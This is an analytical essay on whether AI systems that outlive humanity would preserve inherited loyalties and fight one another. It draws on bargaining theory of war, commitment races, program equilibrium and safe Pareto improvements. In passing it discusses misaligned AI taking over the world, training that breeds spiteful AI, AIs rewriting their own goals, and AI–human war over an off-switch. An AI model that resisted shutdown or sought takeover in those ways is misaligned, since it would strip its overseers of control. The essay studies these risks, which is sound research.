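Human loyalties weaken as people die and their children grow up with other concerns. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI could prevent this. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. An institution run by such AI could store a detailed description of its values, or even an entire artificial mind that could judge how they apply to new cases. Digital error correction would prevent the record from degrading, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents.

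AI systems may stop acting on even a perfect record, because they may change as they learn. The three writers suggest that an institution could start a fresh copy from the original mind whenever it faced an important decision. Other AI systems could supervise those that needed long experience to do their work. Many copies with slightly different experiences could also judge the same question separately and vote. If each of 11 copies had an independent 10% chance of drifting to the wrong answer, the majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Voting would help much less against a flaw the copies shared, because their mistakes would not be independent.

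Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could pursue its values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Their examples of such values include democratic decision-making, reverence for a religion, and a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. The same method could also preserve the goal that State A must defeat State B. They claim only that such stability is feasible, and they acknowledge that perhaps almost nobody would want to create an institution whose goal they could never change.

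Their longest estimates also depend on the institution having no serious military or economic rival, so that it can watch everyone else and stop any threat early. Two enemies cannot both meet this condition, because each is an outside force that could destroy the other. Some of the precautions would also be dangerous in a war. A very cautious institution might stop its AIs from studying questions that could change their values, or even halt technological progress, and it would probably lose to a rival that kept improving its weapons. Two AIs might be able to keep their loyalties for a million years, but their rivalry would probably end much sooner, because one could win or they could settle.

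Some people who find lock-in important are still cautious about the argument. *Weak point in “most important century”*, an online essay, lists the argument among the weakest parts of its author's case that this century could determine the very long-term future, and describes the author's main earlier treatment of the subject as hand-wavy.

A more basic objection is that a misaligned AI would have no loyalty to preserve. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people, and say that without substantial progress, misaligned AI could end up ruling the world. Copying and error correction would preserve that AI's goals just as well as they would preserve the goals its developers intended.

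An AI's loyalty to State A is therefore more likely to outlast humans if a pandemic kills them than if an AI takes over. The scenario *AI 2027* describes an arms race between the United States and China, but an AI built in such a race need not care which country wins.

Some human influence would survive misalignment. A disloyal AI could still hold State A's missiles and find State B's hidden software in its power stations. Training might also make it hostile without making it loyal. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni describe developers who train several systems together and repeatedly keep the one with the highest score. A system can win by lowering its competitors' scores, so the process may favour systems that like to harm competitors. This could happen even if the developers got every other goal wrong. Such general hostility to rivals would outlast hatred of a particular country because it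 would not depend on that country's existence.

### Fights the principals would not have wanted

In the series that includes *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni distinguish conflict that an AI's human principal would endorse from conflict that the principal would not. A conflict is unendorsed if the principal would have rejected it on reflection when the AI was deployed, not when the fighting starts, so the definition can still be applied after the principal has died.

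The two kinds of conflict need different remedies. If a government wants its AI to start a war, better engineering will not help, and someone has to change the government's mind. Better design or training might prevent a war that would have appalled the government.

An inherited rivalry can lead to either kind of fight. A leader of State A might order an AI to destroy State B even if State A has already been destroyed, and might still stand by that order after careful thought. By one account, Perimeter was meant to calm hotheaded officials by assuring them that revenge would follow whatever happened, which assumes they wanted retaliation even after their own deaths. By contrast, officials who ordered an AI to hold a strait were probably thinking of a world where ships and crews still used it, and few of them would have chosen to have machines fight over it after everyone was gone.

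Clifton and colleagues ask how an AI that is trying to do what its principal wants could still get into a conflict the principal would not endorse. It might negotiate badly, or misunderstand how much its principal would sacrifice to avoid a war. While the principal is alive, the AI can guard against such mistakes by asking before it does anything irreversible. Once humans are gone, it can rely only on what it learned about them earlier.

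A government could prepare for this by giving its AI orders that expire. An order to hold the strait might lapse if no authorised person renewed it for a year. But the enemy would then have a reason to kill everyone who could renew the order, or to cut them off from the AI until the year passed. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system so that it could still retaliate if its leaders were killed. A state that feared the same kind of attack would be reluctant to give its AI orders that expired once nobody was left to renew them.

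## Why capable agents might fight although fighting is wasteful

An inherited order or a shortage of electricity gives two AI systems something to quarrel over, but they would still have a reason to settle, because fighting destroys things both could have used, as in the earlier example of two systems fighting over computing capacity. States know this and still go to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked how rational opponents could end up at war, and researchers on AI conflict have since borrowed much of his answer.

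### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1, such as a region full of power stations, and x is the share that goes to A. If they fight, A wins the whole region with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. The war costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, in the same units as the prize. A can therefore expect p − c_A from fighting, and B can expect 1 − p − c_B. A prefers peace if its share is larger than p − c_A. B keeps 1 − x, so it prefers peace if A's share is smaller than p + c_B. Any share between these limits is better than war for both:

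p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

This is the bargaining range. If A would win 60% of the time and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Its width is the sum of the two losses, so it exists whenever fighting causes any loss. Greater strength would get A better terms, but a deal would still be possible. If A would win 90% of the time, the range would run from 0.8 to 1, and B would do better to give up most of the region than to fight.

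The model assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that the prize is divisible, and that neither side prefers a gamble to a sure share of the same average value. Fearon thinks all three are fairly undemanding.

Many theorists have blamed war on anarchy, the lack of any authority above states to stop them from using force. Fearon objects that this explains why war is possible but not why anyone would choose it over a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. The same objection applies to the idea that AI systems would fight because no human court or government was left to restrain them. For them to fight, something more specific would have to prevent them from finding or keeping a deal.

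Clifton and colleagues apply Fearon's theory to AGIs, which they model as agents that always choose the action with the highest expected value by their own goals. They argue informally that, apart from a few cases they consider implausible, such agents end up in a costly conflict only if they keep relevant information private, cannot commit to a settlement, or fail to coordinate on one. We cannot tell how likely war is from these causes alone. *War Is in the Error Term*, an article about Fearon's theory, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

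### Private information

Two sides that disagree about who would win may find no settlement they both prefer to war. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, B puts A's chance at 0.35, and each side would lose 0.1 of the value in dispute by fighting, whoever wins. A then demands at least a 0.6 share, but B concedes at most 0.45. In general, no settlement satisfies both when A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's by more than their combined losses from fighting. Here the estimates differ by 0.35 and the losses add up to 0.2.

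Rational agents, however, should learn from the disagreement itself. If A is confident of winning, B should suspect that A knows something B does not. Two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of their chances, so they could resolve the disagreement by showing each other what they know. The remaining question is why they would not do so.

One reason is that revealing a strength can destroy it. Suppose A has found a flaw in the software that controls B's power grid. A's chance of winning is 0.7 if it can use the flaw and 0.35 if it cannot. If A proves its strength by revealing the flaw, B will repair it, and A will then get at most 0.45 by bargaining. Attacking without revealing the flaw is worth 0.6. A could claim to know of a flaw without giving details, but a weaker A would make the same claim, so B has no reason to believe it.

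Fearon finds a similar problem in the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately, partly because it had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region. Japan was willing to compromise, but it could not have convinced the Russians of its strength without revealing how it planned to fight.

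War can also break out when both sides agree about their relative strength. Suppose both know that A would win 60% of the time, but A does not know how much a war would cost B. A thinks there is a 60% chance that the cost is 0.3 and a 40% chance that it is 0.1. If A demands 0.7, B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.9, B accepts if its cost is 0.3 and fights if its cost is 0.1. The larger demand is worth 0.74 to A on average, compared with 0.7 for the smaller one, because A has a 60% chance of getting 0.9 and a 40% chance of a war worth 0.5. A therefore demands 0.9 and knowingly accepts a 40% risk of war.

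B could announce that it would lose little by fighting, but it would announce the same thing if it would lose a lot. Fearon shows that in a model of this kind, announcements that carry no penalty normally don't change the risk of war. To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined system would not dare to do, such as moving armed drones to the border, and doing so may start the war. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because they knew that Russia had a reason to give it whether or not it would fight.

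If several AI systems remain, one might also fight over something minor to show the others that it does not give in easily. The fight would make no sense if that system had only one rival.

Better reasoning could prevent some of these wars. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their chances of winning after an opponent proved unexpectedly firm. That suggests human disagreements about strength come partly from poor reasoning, which more capable agents might avoid. Better reasoning would not help with A's software flaw, where both sides already reason perfectly well. Machines may be able to prove how strong they are without revealing the secret behind their strength, for example by letting copies of themselves inspect each other, but they may lack the technical ability to do this.

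Private information is also a poor explanation of long wars. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that after a few years of fighting, each side usually knows a good deal about the other's abilities and determination. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. In 1939, Britain went to war after becoming more certain about Hitler's aims. If two AIs fought because of a hidden software flaw, the first attack might reveal it and allow them to return to bargaining, so a war that lasted decades would probably have another cause.

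### Shifting power

A deal can fail even if the two sides know everything about each other. Suppose A and B have a prize of 1 to divide in each of two periods, and A's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.8 in the first period to 0.2 in the second. Each side would lose 0.1 in a war, and a war in the first period would settle both periods. If A attacks at once, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it waits, it can get at most 1 in the first period and 0.3 in the second, because B could then expect 0.7 from fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 to A, so A attacks.

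Both sides would have been better off with an enforceable agreement. If A received 0.8 in each period, it would end up with 1.6 and B with 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 B can expect from the war. But by the second period B could get 0.7 by fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.2, and A can foresee this. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides want the deal but one of them would later gain by breaking it.

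Fearon stresses that a declining side goes to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It does not need to expect an attack, hate the rival or doubt the rival's intentions. Two AIs whose makers had been close allies would face the same choice, so humans would have started such a war only if their rivalry had caused the shift in power.

The size and speed of the shift matter. If A's chance fell only to 0.5, peace could be worth as much as 1.6 to A, enough for it to wait. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within a single period is larger than the surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side gets what it could secure by fighting. If the shift is slow, the rising side can make up for each small change with a small concession.

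States usually gain on each other over years or decades, but an AI might gain on its rival overnight by finishing a training run, doubling its hardware or finding a better design for itself. If better designs lead quickly to still better ones, the next shift in power could be larger than the last, and no concession the rising system could make today would compensate its rival for it. The leading AI models today are often overtaken. If such a lead decided wars, every leader would expect to lose its advantage and would have a reason to attack while it was still ahead.

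If the lead changes often, the systems might also become more patient, since an AI that expects to be ahead again in two months loses little by waiting. The danger of a fight is greatest when both sides expect a shift in power to be permanent. And if two systems improve at the same pace, their chances against each other may not change, however powerful both become.

The rising side would often benefit from limiting its own advantage. Suppose B shares its new design with A, so that A's chance falls only to 0.5. They can then agree on a division that gives A 1.5 and B 0.5, which is better for B than the 0.3 it could expect from a war. Similarly, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some as well. The offer works only if A can tell that B has shared everything important.

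A concession can shift power if the thing in dispute is useful in war. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the refusal led to the Winter War. Computing capacity, electricity and chip factories would all be useful in a war between AIs. An AI that gave up a tenth of its computers to avoid a war would be weaker when its rival made the next demand.

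Fearon adds that this should lead to war only if even the smallest possible concession would greatly change the odds of winning. Two AIs could divide computing capacity one chip at a time, checking after each transfer that neither had gained too much. They could not gradually divide the only factory able to make new chips, or a secret design that is useless until a system has all of it.

Powell describes a different problem, which would matter for systems that expect to last a long time. Suppose that two equally strong AIs share a prize of 1 in each of ten periods, and that each must use 0.1 per period on defences to keep the other from attacking. An even split leaves each with 0.4 per period, or 4 in total. In a war, each side would lose 0.5, but the winner would take the whole prize and no longer need defences, so each can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5, or 4.5. Both therefore prefer war to an armed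 peace. They would prefer disarmament to either, since it would give them 5 each, but neither can rely on the other to stay disarmed. The longer they expect to exist, the more they would lose to defences in an armed peace. If there are other rivals, war gains the winner less because it would still need its defences.

First-strike advantage creates another commitment problem, since two systems that would both prefer peace may each be tempted to attack before the other does.

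### Indivisible stakes

Some prizes are useless if divided, such as the master key to a satellite network. *Conflict*, a section of an AI safety textbook, lists such indivisible issues among the factors that might lead AI agents to fight instead of negotiating. Fearon accepts that indivisibility could lead to war but doubts that it explains many wars. One side could give up the key in exchange for something else, or the two could take turns holding it. They could also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to allocate construction contracts without a war.

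Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is never a separate cause of war. War over an indivisible prize is a lottery that also harms both sides, so both would prefer a peaceful lottery with the same odds. Suppose the prize is worth 1, A would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, while the peaceful lottery is worth 0.6 and 0.4. But if B loses the peaceful lottery, it has nothing and could still expect 0.3 from a war. B will accept the result only if something binds it to do so, which makes this a commitment problem too.

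The same reasoning applies to AIs that like to gamble. Suppose A's project gets no benefit from less than 90% of a region's electricity. A would then prefer a 60% chance of taking everything to a guaranteed 70% share. No split in the ordinary bargaining range would give A enough, but both sides would still do better with a lottery than with a war at the same odds, because the lottery wouldn't waste anything.

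### Commitment races

AGIs may be much better than states at revealing information and making binding promises, but Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why AGIs might still fight. First, an AI could take a long time to redesign itself to be easier for others to understand, and it would fall behind in the meantime. Second, AIs might become able to start a destructive war before they can examine a rival's mind or build a successor that both sides trust. Third, very complex systems might never be able to disclose everything, because others might only be able to learn how willing they are to fight by running resource-intensive simulations of them.

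The first two reasons apply mainly to an early stage of development. Systems that had taken over the world might be past that stage, but systems left running after a pandemic might not be. Partial progress could even make conflict worse, since an AI that gets better at making believable threats may make more of them.

Even perfectly reliable commitments can lead to war if they are incompatible. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose purely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in. It also gives in to threats itself if resisting would be worse for it, unless it is worried about its reputation. Whoever commits first therefore tends to get the better outcome. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws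 away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash. If both do this at the same moment, they crash.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AGIs each think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

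A small difference in how two AIs define a fair share can be enough to make them fight. Suppose they have 100 units of computing capacity to divide. A could use all 100, but B could use only 50. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in economics, maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which here gives each of them 50. Another standard rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, so A gets about 67 and B about 33, two thirds of what each could use. If A has committed itself to punishing anyone who offers it less than 67, and B to punishing anyone who offers it less than 50, they will fight over 17 units, although each has asked only for what it considers fair.

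Kokotajlo argues that intelligent systems might see this coming and still not avoid it. Both sides would benefit if both learned more before committing, but each gains by committing earlier, while it can still influence the other. Brutal threats and wasteful fights are fairly rare among humans today, but few humans can bind themselves for life. An AI might be able to do so by changing its code, and it might also be harder than a human to punish for making threats. He presents all this as a serious possibility, not the default outcome.

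Humans could start such a race, and AIs could continue it after humans are gone. An AI's early commitments could include threats it made for a government that no longer exists and rules about retaliation that its developers built in. If two AIs' commitments came into conflict after everyone was dead, the AIs would be fighting a war that humans had started and neither AI had chosen.

The main reply is that commitments can have conditions. In the example above, A could commit to demanding 67 units unless B had made an incompatible commitment, in which case both would use a second method to settle the matter. Clifton and colleagues suggest a series of such fallbacks, each taking effect if the previous one fails. The two AIs could also treat commitments as final only after a fixed delay, so that each had time to see what the other intended and withdraw.

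Adding conditions to commitments reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The two systems might choose different fallbacks. A badly chosen fallback could also encourage greed. If the systems always split the difference between their demands, for example, each gains by demanding more. And an AI that committed itself before it thought of adding conditions may be unable to add them later. The online essay *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* is probably about right. Its author expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds several of the usual arguments for that conclusion unconvincing and overconfident.

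Two AIs might also fight because they fail to coordinate. Each might expect the other to back down, or they might settle into hostility even though friendship would be equally stable and better for both. Clifton and colleagues think the second case is unlikely among rational agents, because both would want to end the hostility and nothing would stop them from saying so.

### Goals that make conflict cheap

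The bargaining range exists because both sides lose something they value by fighting. An AI with unusual goals might not mind these losses, like the two AIs in the earlier example that each wanted only to hold more provinces than the other. For them the range has no width, and they would have no reason to prefer a lottery without those losses to a war.

Clifton and colleagues describe two kinds of agent that might lose nothing by fighting. A purely spiteful agent acts as though its goal were to make another agent's goals fail. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent forever than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. Two unforgiving AIs that wanted different settlements would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither had chosen to make any.

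They consider such extreme goals unlikely, but milder versions also make war more likely by narrowing the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Suppose again that A would win 60% of the time and that each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. If each AI values a loss to the other half as much as an equal gain of its own, the other's loss from fighting offsets half of its own, and the range shrinks from between 0.5 and 0.7 to between about 0.57 and 0.63. If each values the other's loss as much as an equal gain of its own, the range shrinks to the single point 0.6, and the AIs have no common interest in avoiding war. With so little room for agreement, a small mistake about the other side's strength could start a war.

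Training that rewards relative performance can favour spite. Evolutionary theorists have studied how natural selection could favour spite and hostility to outsiders for similar reasons. Clifton and colleagues also worry about AIs that learn their goals from human behaviour. People often act more aggressively than they would approve of on reflection, and an AI that failed to correct for this might mistake the aggression for something they wanted.

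### From war with humans to war between AIs

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses the bargaining model to study a war between humans and AGIs of roughly human power. He considers only such AGIs because the model is of little use when one side is so much stronger that it can win with almost no losses. He argues that three problems would be unusually severe in such a conflict: the difficulty of measuring what AIs can do, rapid shifts in power, and a lack of shared limits that could keep a war from escalating. Some of these problems apply better than others to a world with only AIs.

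Nobody knows how to turn an AI's test scores into a chance of winning a war. There has never been a war against AIs, the weapons might be new, and AIs trained in one setting can behave unexpectedly in another. Goldstein adds that humans and AIs may interpret the same evidence differently, and that many people would be too confident of victory because they think of AIs as obedient tools.

Much of this uncertainty about relative strength would remain in a first war between AIs. They would have no record of past wars to learn from, and each might be unable to predict its own performance, let alone its rival's. But human overconfidence would be gone, and two AIs that learned from similar data would probably reason more alike. An AI that had its rival's published weights might also test its attacks on a copy. Disagreements about strength should therefore be less common between similar AIs than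 between AIs and humans, though AIs with very different designs would benefit less.

Of the reasons humans and AIs might fight, shifting power applies to fights between AIs with the fewest changes. Goldstein expects AIs to gain on humanity as developers use more data and computing power, and perhaps as AIs improve themselves. He is especially concerned about sudden jumps in ability, because a smooth change leaves more room for bargaining. Power would mostly shift in one direction between humans and AIs, but it could shift back and forth between AIs, depending on the difference between their rates of improvement. A dispute over whether a rival AI may improve itself would be as hard to settle as the one Goldstein foresees with humans, since even a small improvement would make the rival a little more powerful. His other example, a dispute over whether humans may keep an off-switch, would have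 no equivalent unless one AI controlled the other's power supply.

A lack of shared limits affects how far a war goes once it has started. Even bitter enemies have often kept to some restrictions, such as not using poison gas or crossing a particular river. According to Goldstein, these limits work because both sides can recognise them without discussion and because each has something similar to lose. AIs might have no civilians, no cities and no fear of germs, so humans would have little to offer them in return for sparing human civilians and cities.

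He illustrates the problem with a simple game. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4. If both wage total war, each gets 0.1. If only one limits the war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side does better by limiting the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Two AIs might reach that confidence more easily. Both would depend on data centres, power stations and cooling, so each could spare the other's cooling plants in return for the safety of its own. If both had learned from human writing, they would know the same borders and rules of war, and each could expect the other to notice them. But the distinction between soldiers and civilians would help little if any copy of an AI could fight. The two AIs' positions would also be less alike if one occupied a single large data centre while the other ran on millions of small devices.

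Some measures that protect humans from AIs could make the AIs more likely to fight one another. Goldstein suggests that people might build AIs with very different designs and ways of thinking, so that the AIs would find it hard to unite against humanity. If humans disappeared anyway, they would leave behind AIs that were poor at judging one another's strength and had few limits in common.

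## How machines could bind themselves to an agreement

Machines that make an agreement might be able to look inside each other to check that the other side means to keep it, and to alter themselves so that they will want to keep it. Governments that sign a treaty can do neither. Researchers have worked out several ways machines could do this, mostly by studying short programs that play simple games. Whether these methods would work for AI systems that outlasted humans depends largely on how much two rivals could find out about each other.

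### Reading a rival's code

Suppose A and B each have missiles and must decide, once and at the same time, whether to dismantle them. If both do, each gets 2. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by keeping its missiles, and the same is true of B. So both keep them and get 1 each, although each could have had 2. Game theorists call this a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Dismantling the missiles is cooperating, and keeping them is defecting.

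In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets each player submit a computer program that makes the decision. Programs can be read as well as run, so each one can inspect the other before choosing. Tennenholtz's example program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit it, both dismantle their missiles. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching to another program, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. A and B cooperate even though they will never meet again and so cannot punish each other later.

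Tennenholtz also proved that programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others were trying to hold it down. If A and B were dividing 100 units of computing capacity, programs could hold them to an even split or to a 65 to 35 split. Reading each other's code could help two AIs keep either deal, but they would still have to choose one, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because neither player can do better than defect against a program that always defects.

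In Tennenholtz's model, a single computer runs both programs, and the players carry out the actions the programs output. With humans gone, A and B would have to build a computer they both trusted and connect it to their missiles.

### Cooperation without identical code

The identical-code program is fragile. Adding one irrelevant comment to a copy would make the original defect against it, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. The code of two AIs from rival companies would have no chance of matching. The AIs could both submit the same short program, written for the occasion, but each would then need some assurance that the other would obey it.

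In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove, from the other program's code, that the other will cooperate with it. No program can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's system of logic proves only true statements. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each needs a proof about the other's choice, and that choice depends on whether the other finds a proof about the first.

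They cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Roughly, if a system of logic can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. This can be proved from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem there is also a proof that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates. They also cooperate if they are written in different programming languages, or if they can search only for proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough.

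FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it defects against unconditional cooperators. If developers had made an AI unable to retaliate, it would do badly against a program like PrudentBot.

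A program can also simulate its opponent's code to see what it does. Two programs that only simulated each other would never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that sometimes cooperates without running a simulation and otherwise copies what its opponent does against it. If it cooperates outright 1% of the time, a chain of simulations runs through about 100 programs on average before one of them cooperates, and all the others copy that choice. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), this approach runs into trouble with three players, because a program that simulates both of the others starts almost two new simulations for every one it runs, and the number grows out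 of control.

It also matters what a program does when it can't prove what its opponent will do. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled what happens when one program defects unless it can prove its opponent will cooperate, and the other cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect. The first defects and keeps its missiles, while the second cooperates and gives up its own. An AI would therefore do better to demand proof of cooperation, and two AIs that both demand it can still cooperate, as the FairBots do.

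### Disclosing secrets on agreed conditions

Reading code would help less if the danger came from private information, as in the earlier example of the flaw in B's power grid. A's chance of winning was 0.7 with the flaw and 0.35 without it, and each side lost the equivalent of 0.1 of the disputed region by fighting. A could not prove that it knew of the flaw without letting B repair it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) proposed that programs able to read each other could disclose such secrets on condition that the other side does not exploit them. B's program could contain a rule that gives A 0.7 of the region if A proves that it has a working flaw, and 0.35 if it does not. A reveals the flaw only after checking that B cannot withdraw the rule. B can repair the flaw immediately, but the division stands. A gets 0.7 instead of the 0.6 it would get by attacking, and B gets 0.3 instead of 0.2.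 If A has no flaw to show, it has no reason to fight, because fighting would get it 0.25 and the rule gives it 0.35. But the rule rewards A for searching B's software for weaknesses, so it may encourage both sides to spy more before they negotiate.

The condition matters because disclosure on its own can backfire. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations in which anyone who learned a party's secret would push that party down to the least it would accept. The party with the secret can end up worse off than if it could prove nothing. For example, if A could prove how much it would lose in a war, B might take A's silence as a sign that A would lose a lot.

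Cryptography offers some of the necessary tools. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes commitment schemes, which work like a sealed envelope. The sender sends a message that fixes a secret without revealing it, then later reveals the secret and proves it has not changed. A could seal its evidence of the flaw before the talks began, and opening it later would show B that A had not found the flaw by using something B disclosed during them. In the type of scheme the paper describes, the sender cannot change the secret no matter how much computing power it has, but the secret stays hidden only while the receiver's computing power is limited. A far more capable rival might therefore be able to read an AI's sealed messages.

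A player can also commit to a rule without showing it. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a method in which a player fixes a hidden rule in advance and the others can tell if the player later departs from it. B could use a method like this to show that it had followed its rule without revealing how much of the region it had been willing to give up.

### Making a failed bargain less destructive

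Two AIs can know everything about each other and still disagree about what is fair, like the earlier pair that had bound themselves to demand 67 and 50 of the same 100 units. A coin toss might not satisfy them, since each may expect the other to give in, or say so just to get better terms.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced an alternative, the safe Pareto improvement, which is an agreement made before the bargaining starts that leaves every player at least as well off however the bargaining turns out. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates it with the game of Chicken. In each pair below, A's payoff comes first.

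| Choices | Original game | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Under the agreement, A and B each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper before driving, having already bound themselves to what each combination will lead to. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which is worth −2 to each on average. For every other combination, B concedes completely, a move it also has in the original game, which gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never choose this move without the agreement, under which A compensates B for making it. For example, if A wrote "dare" and B wrote "swerve", A pays B 3, leaving A with 5 and B with 3.

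The agreement changes all the payoffs in proportion. If it only made crashes less harmful, both sides would dare more often. Instead, daring is the better choice only if the other side is more than 5/6 likely to swerve, just as in the original game. Each side can therefore expect the other to choose as it would have without the agreement. Both gain even if they disagree completely about who would have backed down.

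For AIs, the crash would be a war, and the agreement would turn some wars into peaceful settlements without ending the dispute. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to programs that read each other. Its construction, called renegotiation, replaces the outcome the programs would have reached with one that is better for both. The AIs that demanded 67 and 50 could keep those demands but add a clause replacing the war with a binding lottery. They would have to write the clause carefully, because a side that risks less by holding out may demand more.

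The method assumes, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld acknowledge, that players will treat two games with the same strategic structure in the same way. That is plausible for agents that care only about payoffs, but nobody has tested it on powerful AIs. Some games also can't be improved this way. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiments with randomly generated games, safe improvements were considerably more common when the players could compensate each other. Their most widely applicable version has the players sell an outside party a contract whose value depends on the result, but if only two AIs were left, there would be no outside party to buy it. Even this version fails when one side's gain is always the other's loss, as with the two AIs that each wanted only to hold more provinces than the other.

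### Changing goals in order to be believed

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers an AI that rewrites its own goals to make its promises believable. An AI would normally protect its goals, because an AI that wants paperclips, for example, expects there to be fewer of them if it stops wanting them. But other agents may treat it better if they can see that its goals have changed.

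In an example from the preprint of Miller and colleagues' paper, an AGI promises someone called Alice a reward if she treats it well. Once she has, the AGI gains nothing by giving her the reward. Alice foresees this and treats it badly, which is worse for both. The AGI would do better if it could give itself a strong aversion to breaking its word and let Alice see that it had. In the same way, A could promise B 10 units of computing capacity next year if B withdrew its drones today, and change its own goals so that breaking the promise would be worse for it than losing 30 units.

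Changing its own goals makes sense for an AI only if it expects the change to serve its old goals, cares how others will treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly observe. Miller and colleagues therefore expect an AI with no serious rivals to leave its goals alone. An AI facing a few powerful rivals would probably change its goals somewhat. Under extreme competition, AIs might give up almost everything they originally wanted and converge on goals that helped them survive. In the story that opens the paper, most of the surviving AIs end up caring a little about each other's original aims. If two AIs had inherited a quarrel from hostile states, such changes could weaken it over time.

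The ability to change its own goals could also make an AI's promises less reliable. People often keep their word to protect their reputation. Miller and colleagues note that reputation counts for less with such an agent, since its past conduct may be a poor guide to its present goals. An AI could also make threats by giving itself a desire for revenge, which could start a commitment race.

### A successor built by both sides

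Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested a more thorough solution in *trade or merge?* (2008), an email to a discussion list. It starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and act without knowing everything about each other. If they merge, they avoid much of this, but they take on managers and employees who pursue their own interests. Two AIs could merge without this conflict of interest by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own. Dai thinks checking a new AI while they built it would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI was running. He concludes that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

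AIs that could not merge in this way might rewrite their own goals to match a common goal, with a trusted third party checking that each had done so. Dai notes that this process could stop before all the AIs are united, because once only two groups are left, there is no third party to check them.

A jointly designed successor could solve the commitment problem that shifting power creates. Once both sides have handed their resources to it, the side that was gaining strength no longer has the means to break the deal. The scenario *AI 2027* includes such a successor, called Consensus-1.

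The two sides still have to decide what the successor should do. Suppose again that A and B contest 100 units of computing capacity, that a war would destroy 20 of them, and that A would win the rest 60% of the time. A can expect 48 units from a war and B can expect 32, so they have 20 units to gain by not fighting. Any split that gives A between 48 and 68 is better than war for both. If x is A's share, the Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains:

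(x − 48)(68 − x).

The product is largest when each side gains 10 units, so A gets 58 and B gets 42.

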